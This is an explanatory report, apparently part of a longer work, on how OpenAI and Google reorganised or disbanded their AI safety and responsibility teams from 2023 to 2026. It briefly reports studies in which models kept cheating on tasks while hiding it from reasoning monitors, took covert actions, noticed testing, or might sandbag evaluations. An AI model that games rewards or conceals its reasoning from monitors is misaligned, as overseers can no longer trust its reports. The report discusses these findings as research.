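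Five of the six said the problem got worse after the board crisis, while the sixth said it had existed from the beginning. If the shortage began in November, Altman's allies may have been punishing the team for Sutskever's vote, or the team may just have lost its best advocate. If it began in July, OpenAI had probably never arranged to deliver the compute. The quarterly reviews make this quite plausible, because they required the team to argue every three months for compute the company had already publicly promised. The people who decided these requests were also responsible for building OpenAI's next models.

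All six sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, and few research groups think they have enough compute. But the six agreed on the main fact, and Leike had said publicly that his team was short of compute. A team member quoted by OODA Loop also said that managers often refused requests for a fraction of the promised compute, though this person may have been one of Kahn's six sources.

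In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research and, if not, what share it was spending (Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024)). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was still honouring the commitment, which he said had always applied to safety work across the company and not to one team. Altman also described it on X as a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

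OpenAI was right that it had never promised all the compute to Superalignment, since the 2023 announcement mentions many teams. But Altman and Kwon had changed what the compute was for. In the announcement, OpenAI promised it for aligning superintelligence and described the safety of current products as separate work. If OpenAI could count all its safety work toward the target, it might meet it with tests and filters that it would need to sell ChatGPT anyway. Altman's post also left out the words "to date", which makes the promise sound larger. Kwon did not tell the senators how much the company had spent.

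It is reasonably clear that the Superalignment team did not get the compute that its members and most outsiders expected. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has broken the pledge as written, because the four years end in July 2027 and the company could in theory still deliver nearly all of the compute at the end. OpenAI also does not appear to have published the numbers needed to check.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

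The spring 2026 trial of Musk's case against OpenAI produced sworn evidence about the team, though little about compute. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich its insiders. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He still supported the decision to fire Altman but said the board had rushed it and taken poor legal advice. His OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion by then, giving him a strong financial reason not to damage the company.

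Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, another safety team that OpenAI later dissolved, testified that the company had come to focus less on research and more on products. She said it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without the kind of work those teams did. On cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed a great deal of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said OpenAI told her about the end of both teams in late 2024. Either she or the reporter must have made a mistake about Superalignment, because OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded that team in May 2024.

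Neither news report mentions any testimony on the 20% pledge. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was on Musk's claims about the charity, so it is not evidence for or against Leike's complaint.

### What former staff could say

Kahn's sources had a particular reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI's exit agreements, which Vox revealed in the week the team ended, barred former staff from criticising the company or disclosing that they had promised not to. Anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it risked losing shares they had already earned, which for long-serving staff could be most of what they owned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*.

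After Vox's report, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. Even if that is true, the provision could still have discouraged people from speaking out, because an employee deciding whether to talk to a reporter in April 2024 had no way of knowing that the company would not enforce it.

OpenAI then told current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whatever they had signed. Altman later said that the company had removed the clauses in May (The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*). In his letter to the senators, Kwon promised not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements, except where OpenAI and the employee had both agreed not to criticise each other. The senators had also asked whether the company might bar critics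 from its organised share sales, which mattered to staff because OpenAI's shares were not traded on a stock exchange. Kwon did not answer that question, but repeated that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's equity.

Former staff could now criticise OpenAI without risking shares they had earned, but they still had to protect its confidential information. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to warn the public. The signatories offered few specific allegations, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their agreements prevented them from saying more. The change made it easier for people to say that they distrusted OpenAI than to show why, because a safety researcher's most useful evidence, such as a test result or a refused request for compute, is often confidential.

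### What continued at OpenAI

John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, took over Leike's responsibilities. He had supported Altman during the board crisis and had led much of the work on training ChatGPT, so he was well placed to get alignment research into products. Less than three months later, in August 2024, he left for Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in the field. His statement is the best evidence in the company's favor because he had seen the budget after the team was broken up, although he had seen it only briefly and still chose to do the work elsewhere.

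By then, the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). This is one critic's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety.

Research the team had begun continued to appear during the summer. In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues, including Sutskever and Leike, described a way to break GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which correspond to ideas people can recognise. Later that month Nat McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. On naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers 63% of the time, but it also reported some bugs that weren't there. In July Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model to write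 solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could check, and found that people could check them more easily too.

These papers closely match the July 2023 plan, which included looking inside models and using AI to help people judge AI. The researchers had done much of this work before May 2024, so a steady flow of papers that summer is weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI was starting after it dissolved the team.

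The papers of 2025 are better evidence. In March, Bowen Baker, who had co-written the weak-to-strong paper and stayed at OpenAI, published a study with colleagues on "reasoning" models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. They found that a weaker model could read those thoughts and catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The study addresses a problem close to the one Superalignment started with, but its weaker model monitors the stronger one instead of teaching it.

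In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information, reducing the rate in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers cautioned that the model had also become more likely to notice when it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists newer work on detecting misalignment in frontier models and on measuring how easily people can monitor them.

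Alignment research continued at OpenAI after the Superalignment team ended in 2024, and some of it was very good. Most of this later work concerns models OpenAI already has, as Altman and Brockman had said it should. OpenAI does not seem to have given any later team the task of solving superintelligence alignment by a fixed date. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the Mission Alignment team of 2024 to 2026 Superalignment's successor. But that team had only seven people when it ended, and its job was to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

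### What continued elsewhere

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight (helping people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge alone), weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. These were the central parts of the OpenAI plan, so Anthropic arguably continued it more than any team at OpenAI did. Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper, also joined Anthropic.

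In June 2025 Burns and Leike helped write an Anthropic paper that extended the idea by removing the supervisor. The researchers had a model label examples itself, looking for a set of answers that were consistent and that it could predict from one another, and then trained it on those labels. On three tasks, including judging which answers people would prefer, it did as well as a model trained on the correct labels. This is impressive next to the 10% that OpenAI's team had recovered on its own preference data, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different models and data. The method also works only for concepts, including preferences, that the model already understands.

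University researchers have continued to work on the original experiment. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three training steps and uses PGR to measure the result. These groups don't need OpenAI's permission or its largest models, because the experiment works with any two models of different strength. But they cannot easily test it on the newest frontier systems, where a failure would matter most.

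Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, its only planned product. This should spare its researchers the competition with product launches that Leike complained about. The company has published very little of its research, so outsiders can't tell how it divides its compute between alignment and making its models more capable.

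## OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, five months after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a policy team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI. Another small team, Mission Alignment, took over some of its projects and lasted until February 2026. Both teams worked mainly through advice and persuasion, and there is no good public evidence that either could block a launch.

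### What AGI Readiness did

Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, led the AGI Readiness team. In his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described moving from research scientist to head of policy research and then to senior adviser for AGI readiness, advising OpenAI's executives and board. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness, meaning the ability of governments and others to manage that AI, including by regulating OpenAI.

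Superalignment's researchers could train a model and measure how well a method worked, but few questions about readiness can be tested this way. Researchers must rely largely on judgment to decide, for example, whether a board knows enough to challenge a chief executive or whether a new law would stop companies cutting corners. People who work on these questions need access to executives more than they need compute.

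Some of the team's subjects were unusual for a company to study. Rosie Campbell, one of its members, worked on tests for dangerous abilities, on rules for AI agents and on whether AI systems might be sentient. When she testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, she said the team had worried particularly about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability, Piedmont Exedra reported.

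Brundage credited the groups he had led with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and safety test results. This is his own assessment, and much of the work probably predates the team's AGI Readiness name. Other companies, including xAI, now publish system cards too.

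### Brundage's reasons for leaving

On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday, according to Fortune (2024). One reason he gave was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the topics he thought important. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable for a company, but for him the limits had "become too much".

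He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and he expected them to take warnings about the speed of AI progress more seriously from someone outside it. Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps in OpenAI's preparations, and he believed he could do more for the world's readiness from outside the company. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

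Miles Brundage's best-known judgment was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. Outlets including Quartz reported this prominently. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree that this was true in 2024. He gave no verdict on whether the labs and the world were on course to be ready by the time they needed to be, because that depended on regulation, on how companies' safety culture developed and on how hard the technical problems proved to be. Still, he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

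Brundage's post is much friendlier to OpenAI than Jan Leike's resignation statement. He encouraged most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, and he did not complain about resources. He thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for comments on earlier drafts. He also disclosed that OpenAI had offered his next project funding and early access to models, and that he had not yet decided whether to accept. The post is therefore good evidence of what he was willing to say publicly with his employer's knowledge, but a poor guide to any harsher criticism he made in private. His verdict on readiness is more striking because he published it under these circumstances.

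Obsolete's *End of an Era* called Brundage one of the last of OpenAI's old guard on safety and governance. It described his exit as another sign that the company "as we knew it, is dead", a much stronger claim than anything Brundage wrote.

### Where the people and projects went

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team without reported layoffs. The team's economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining members joined other teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam, the head of Mission Alignment, to hand over some of the projects.

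Campbell left at the end of 2024. She testified that team members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. In her farewell message to colleagues, she thanked the company for supporting "neglected, slightly weird" policy research and said she was sad that she could find no place to continue it. She also wrote that OpenAI's mission was not simply to build AGI, and that its current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

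Campbell and Brundage seem to have differed about the board. Campbell told the court that the directors who replaced two departing members after the November 2023 crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience, according to Piedmont Exedra. Brundage wrote that recent additions to the board were steps in the right direction. They may have meant different directors, because OpenAI appointed more during 2024.

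The economists kept their group, but some later doubted its independence. At least two quit in 2025 over what they saw as censorship, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, which summarises a Wired report based on four sources. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the group was drifting from real research and acting as the company's propaganda arm. Shortly afterwards, Kwon told staff in a memo that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects.

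There is little evidence that the break-up of AGI Readiness caused this dispute. Brundage had left partly because of limits on publishing, so he might not have been able to protect the economists from them. The episode shows that a group can keep its name and subject through a reorganisation and still lose the confidence of some of its researchers.

### Brundage's work on outside audits

Brundage later co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched publicly in January 2026. It aims to make outside audits of frontier AI companies effective and universal. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines such an audit as one in which a third party rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

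Fortune (2026) reported that the institute's main product so far is a long paper on how such audits could work, which Brundage wrote with more than 30 safety researchers and governance experts. AVERI has raised $7.5 million. Some of it came from employees of AI companies, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder. Audits could spread without a government requirement, since insurers and large business customers could demand them first.

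On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and AVERI's case for auditing whole companies instead of single models. Auditing whole companies makes sense because an auditor who tests one released model learns little about how the developer guards its other models, or uses them internally before outsiders know they exist.

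This is close to what Brundage did at OpenAI, where he assessed how well the company was prepared and reported the gaps. He could tell the board things that no outsider could know, but the public never learned what he told it. An auditor could publish at least some of its conclusions, but only after a company gave it access, which AVERI cannot require.

### What kind of team Mission Alignment was

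Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day that chief technology officer Mira Murati and two senior researchers said they were leaving. He told staff that Achiam would head the team and work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Platformer reported that the Mission Alignment team promoted OpenAI's mission, which conflicts with other accounts of the team's purpose. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) described that purpose in terms of the company's AI models. Ropek described it in terms of safe and trustworthy AI, and The Next Web described the team as a successor to Superalignment.

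OpenAI's own material mostly supports Platformer's account. The speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a record of a public event, describes Achiam as helping the organisation in "defining and evangelizing the mission". At the event, he said that as head of the team he had concentrated on AI's effects on international security, ways for philanthropies to use AI, and new kinds of risk that present safety frameworks might not cover. None of the work he described involved training or testing models. He had started in technical safety research, but said he had gradually come to think that some safety questions require negotiation with society about which risks are acceptable.

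The "safe, trustworthy" wording seems to describe OpenAI's Alignment team. The company's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment* uses it for that team, whose researchers train models, design tests of the models' behaviour and develop ways for people to supervise them. Another advertisement, for a research manager on the same team, has the same sentence. Reporters who used those words for Achiam's team, Mission Alignment, had probably confused it with the Alignment team.

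Mission Alignment was separate from OpenAI's alignment research group, the Alignment team, which was still advertising for researchers after OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026. The change did not close the company's main effort to make its models safe.

Data Phoenix reported that the Mission Alignment team explained OpenAI's mission and AI's impact to employees and the public, and also tried to ensure that the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission. Its role was therefore a little broader than promoting the mission. This work and the projects it inherited from Brundage make the team a partial successor to AGI Readiness. Despite the similar name, it had little in common with Superalignment.

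OpenAI changed its stated mission while Achiam's team existed. Its tax filings for 2022 and 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. OpenAI maintained that the new words served the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argued that leaving out safety would make it hard to hold the company's boards accountable for it. Nobody has reported whether the team had a say in the change.

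### The end of the team and the chief futurist

Early in 2026, OpenAI moved the six or seven members of its Mission Alignment team to other teams and described this as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving business. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI said the staff would continue similar work but did not disclose their new posts. The explanation is plausible for a team this small, but it is impossible to check because "similar work" could mean almost anything for people whose job was to think about the company's mission.

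Achiam became chief futurist on 11 February. He wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that he would study how the world would change in response to AI, and that Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community, would join him. In his first paper in the post, which was about international security, Achiam, Pruet and other colleagues argued that experts' forecasts of AI's effects differ so widely that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, since governments preparing for different futures may misjudge one another.

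Achiam planned to publish an essay about every two weeks and called the role "novel and experimental". He also said he liked taking part in OpenAI's discussions about how its technology would appear in the world, and to "give my two cents" in favour of the public interest. The Chinese journalist 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, reported that the February change took away Achiam's power to review new products before launch. His own account is some evidence against this, because it sounds like that of a respected colleague with a standing invitation to comment. OpenAI does not appear to have said that he ever had such a power, and neither Altman's announcement nor the company's biography of him mentions it.

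Achiam announced his resignation in early July 2026, less than five months after taking the post, and said his last working day would be 24 July, according to ifeng's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). He had testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit two months earlier, so he was hardly an open opponent of the company when he left. 吕 reported that Achiam said no particular event had prompted the decision, and that he could also pursue the mission outside a leading lab now that the whole world knew what AI could do.

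By August, Achiam was one of several safety and policy leaders who had left OpenAI around the time it reorganised its safety teams in July. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), an unnamed source said people saw the wider run of executive departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The source may not have had Achiam in mind.

### Does it matter if nobody had to listen?

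The case for not worrying about these closures is stronger than critics usually allow. OpenAI's formal procedure for releasing a model did not depend on either team. If the company's leaders were ignoring Brundage's advice, they lost nothing when it stopped, and if they valued it, they could get similar advice elsewhere. Brundage himself thought some policy research is better done outside companies. Keeping a powerless adviser also carries a risk, because outsiders may take the job title as proof that the company's leaders listen to the adviser.

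A formal check covers only the risks that someone has already listed. OpenAI's testers look for the dangerous abilities named in the Preparedness Framework, and a risk gets into a document like that only after someone notices it and persuades others that it is serious. People who cannot block a launch often do this work. Brundage's teams had no evident power to delay a model, but by his account they got the company to bring in outside testers and publish system cards. Later launch reviewers benefit from that work without having to argue for it again.

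An adviser inside the company also knows more than one outside it. Brundage accepted that he would lose access to some information by leaving, but thought public information was enough to justify urgency. It is probably enough to persuade Congress that AI is advancing fast, but telling OpenAI's board where the company's preparations fall short requires seeing its unreleased models and internal plans.

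The loss of the AGI Readiness team probably had little effect on any particular launch and a larger effect on work on questions that no product team owns. The best evidence for the larger effect is that Campbell wanted to keep working on such questions and could not find a job at OpenAI that would let her. The effect on launches is less certain. Neither Brundage nor OpenAI has published the advice he gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever changed a decision.

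In July 2026, OpenAI started a small team with a similar brief, called Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, announced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he would lead it. The team would cover catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labour market and relations between AI labs and governments. It would work on both OpenAI's internal governance and public policy, including proposals for legislation. Ball and Achiam overlapped at OpenAI for less than three weeks.

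Ball's team may well have more influence than Brundage's did, since it has a mandate to work with the technical staff, the lawyers and the executives. But it reports to Kwon, whereas Brundage described the executives and the board as the audience for his advice. Its two jobs could also conflict, because a team that helps draft the company's position on a new law will find it awkward to tell the company that the law should be stricter.

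## Google's responsibility teams, 2022 to 2026

Google has moved its responsibility staff between departments more often than it has closed their teams. In 2022 many of its ethics researchers worked in Google Research under Marian Croak, whom the company had put in charge after the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper. A separate Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) checked projects against the company's AI principles. Google moved most of RESIN to its trust and safety staff in January 2024. That April it moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to bring them closer to the people building its models. In September 2026 it moved about 90 responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

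### Reviews that depended on the principles

RESIN had a clearer role than Croak's researchers because reviewing projects was its main job. Google does not appear to have published how many of the team's 500 or more reviews in 2023 led the company to change or drop a project.

RESIN's founder left her role in the month Google moved the team. Digital Watch places trust and safety within the global affairs division, so some of Google's responsibility staff worked there well before the DeepMind team arrived in 2026.

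The move may have changed the work as well as the reporting line. In his April 2024 memo, which Google published, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that the company had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into trust and safety and was investing more in testing AI there. Those teams presumably included RESIN. Testing a model is a different job from asking whether a project fits the company's principles. Testing can show that face-recognition software makes too many mistakes, but someone still has to decide whether Google should sell accurate face recognition to the police, a question the company once answered by limiting its service to public figures. Pichai mentioned only the testing, though trust and safety may well do both jobs.

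Reviews of this kind are also only as strict as the principles they apply. In 2018, after protests over a military contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted that promise in February 2025, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In April 2026 it signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

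Under the 2018 wording, a reviewer could have asked for explicit limits on weapons and surveillance in such a contract, but would have needed other grounds after the deletion. Google weakened this check by editing a public document, and the edit would have had the same effect wherever the reviewers worked.

### Into DeepMind in 2024

In April 2023, Google merged its Brain lab, where the Ethical AI team had started, with DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, led the combined lab. Two people told Fortune (2023) that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, would leave management. The responsible-AI teams stayed in Google Research, so for the next year they worked in a different organisation from many of the people developing Gemini.

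Pichai's memo ended that arrangement. He moved the remaining teams that built models from Research into DeepMind and left Research to concentrate on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. He also moved Research's responsible-AI teams into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". This made sense, because in Research they would have had to ask another organisation for access to the models they studied.

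How much a team gains from being close to developers depends on what it does. In a 2024 update on its responsibility work, Google gave the example of a paper that categorized the harms of AI systems, which informed the company's risk assessments before launches. Reviewers can use such a list without meeting the people who wrote it. Model cards had also spread through Google while their inventors worked in a research lab with no authority over products. Pichai's argument is strongest for testing a model during training, because the testers need unfinished versions of it and help from busy developers.

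Pichai probably also had a recent embarrassment in mind. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* noted that Google had paused Gemini's image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, some of which replaced white people with people of other races. Pichai did not mention this in the memo, but he promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more testing to make answers "accurate and responsive to our users' prompts". Those aims are sensible for a company with a faulty product, but narrower than those of the old Ethical AI team.

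Pichai ended the memo by warning employees that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He was writing to the whole company, not specifically to its ethics researchers, but those who studied the political effects of Google's products might have wondered how far the warning applied to their work.

The 2024 changes left Google's responsibility staff mainly in two places, DeepMind and trust and safety. That division lasted at least until February 2026, when Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, and Helen King, DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, together introduced the company's annual responsible AI report (Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*).

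### Out of DeepMind in 2026

By the summer of 2026, DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines in recent months, and several well-known researchers had left for rivals. On 5 August, Hassabis gave up daily control to become the lab's chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over and now reports directly to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers. That list does not include responsibility staff, though a short announcement could easily leave them out.

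Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the rest of Google was gradually absorbing the lab. A company spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Google's California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team had about 90 members and that the move was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

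The team tested whether Google's models could help someone cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, which is preparedness work. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on users, which is closer to responsible AI.

Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to decide what to study. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

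The worry about independence is reasonable but not clear-cut. At DeepMind, the team worked for a lab that badly needed to release its next model, while an executive in another division has less to lose if a test delays Gemini. The testers could conceivably find it easier to report bad news there. But global affairs has its own interests. If the team found that long conversations with Gemini made some users more depressed, that would mainly be a problem at DeepMind for the people trying to launch the model. In global affairs, the finding could also help legislators who wanted a law that the team's new colleagues were lobbying against. Dean Ball's new team at OpenAI faces a similar conflict.

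The worry about access is more serious. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of what testers can miss from a distance. In one training run, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning it wrote out before answering. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who had only the written reasoning might have concluded that the model had become more honest. A tester would need to know about the training mistake to understand the change, and people who work beside the developers are more likely to hear about such mistakes.

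The refused transfers look bad because they suggest that staff could not act on their objections even by changing jobs within the company. But Google may have refused them to keep the team whole. Few people know how to test a model for biological risks, and the testing might have suffered if several had moved to research groups at once. That would be a good reason from the company's point of view, but it would do little for someone who had joined DeepMind to work in a research lab.

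The internal email and the staff's message-board discussions, both of which the Journal saw, are strong evidence that the move was planned and that some of the team disliked it. They can't show whether the staff's fears came true, because staff expressed them before the move took effect. It is also unclear how many of the 90 shared those fears.

### Whether it was the same team

The public evidence doesn't establish that the team Google moved out of DeepMind in 2026 was the same one it had moved in during 2024. Pichai did not name the teams he moved in 2024 or say how many people they had, and Google does not appear to have described the 2026 team's origins.

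DeepMind also worked on dangerous abilities in AI models before the people from Research arrived. In its 2024 update, Google describes a 2023 DeepMind paper on new risks that more powerful general-purpose models might bring, such as cyber attacks, and on tests that could give early warning of them. The 2026 team's weapons testing resembles that work much more than anything Croak's organisation was known for. The studies of chatbot users could have come from either group. Some of the people who moved in 2024 may well have been among the 90, since they had joined the same laboratory to work on similar subjects. The 2026 team may therefore be partly descended from the earlier ones.

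Other safety staff stayed in DeepMind. The lab's AGI safety and alignment team researches how to keep very capable AI systems under control, and there is no report that Google moved it. Anca Dragan, who had led DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment since 2024, wrote the October post on Argon with Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher. Google seems to have kept technical safety research in the lab while moving out the people who assessed the models' effects on the world. Weapons testing fits awkwardly with the work assessing effects, because it depends on early access to unreleased models.

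Staying in the lab does not guarantee influence either. Alex Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, in the same organisation as Gemini's developers. He resigned in June 2026 over the deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini. He said he had campaigned against it inside the company for months without success and had tried to win over Dean, then the chief scientist.

### Two moves, two reasons

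In 2024 Pichai wanted responsibility staff to be near the people who build models. That year's changes put some of them in DeepMind and others in trust and safety, which separated them from one another. In 2026 the company wanted responsibility staff to be closer together. The move that year seems to have reduced the separation, but also to have taken the DeepMind staff away from the developers. Both times, Google mentioned only the groups it had brought closer together.

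Google could have had good reasons to change its mind. By 2026 it had more settled testing procedures, including version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, which sets out the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Once a company has agreed what to test and how, a team in another division can run many of the tests, as long as the developers hand over the model in time. Google's products also had far more users by then. The Gemini app alone had more than 950 million a month, so people studying the effects of chatbots might have gained from working with the staff who handle users' complaints and abuse.

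Google did not make either argument in its statement to the Journal. Pichai had reorganised in 2024 to bring the teams closer to the models, and Google also did not explain why that closeness mattered less two years later.

Both moves also came during larger reorganisations that had other purposes. In 2024 Google was gathering its model builders in one place, and in 2026 it was integrating DeepMind more closely with the rest of the company. Executives probably decided on the larger change first, then found a place in it for the responsibility teams. If so, the official reasons may be sincere, but they better explain why the new arrangement was acceptable than why Google wanted it.

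### Who tests Gemini after the move

Before September 2026, DeepMind controlled most of the process for deciding whether a new Gemini model was safe to release. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed ethics and safety assessments, and outside firms including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode helped test Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A DeepMind forum called Launch Review then approved model releases, according to Google's February 2026 report on AI responsibility.

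King described the standard in a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. She said that if a model was reaching a critical level of ability and Google lacked the right safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached the threshold, citing tests the company ran throughout development.

Gemini 4 Argon was the first major test of the new arrangement. Google documented the model in October, about a month after the move. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to influence people on a dangerous scale. Google had independent outside testers evaluate the model in all three areas. It also checked whether Argon could detect that it was being tested for weapons risks and might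 deliberately underperform.

The Argon report also has a long section on loss of control, where Google considers whether the model might escape human oversight or speed up AI research. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, but it did find that AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved.

The weapons testing therefore continued after the move, and the tests remained broad. Google gave particular attention to harmful manipulation, devoting about eleven pages to whether Argon had reached the critical threshold for it, roughly twice as many as for the same question about weapons.

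It is harder to trace what happened to the team's other job, studying chatbots' psychological effects on users. A chatbot can harm a lonely or unwell user even when nobody misuses it and the model remains under control, so this research does not fit neatly into the framework's main categories. The framework's section on manipulation may draw on some of the same research, but it addresses a different danger. A reader of Google's frontier safety tests might not notice if the company cut back its studies of ordinary users.

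Google does not appear to have said which of its teams ran the tests on Argon. The people it moved to global affairs probably still do much of the weapons testing, since that was their job and Google did not let those who asked transfer to research. DeepMind's own researchers probably handle most of the work on alignment and loss of control. Argon is early and fairly weak evidence of how the new structure works, because Google was already training Gemini 4 by early August and the team may have planned or finished some of the tests while still in DeepMind. A model that Google develops entirely after September 2026 will be a better guide to whether the testers still get the access they need.

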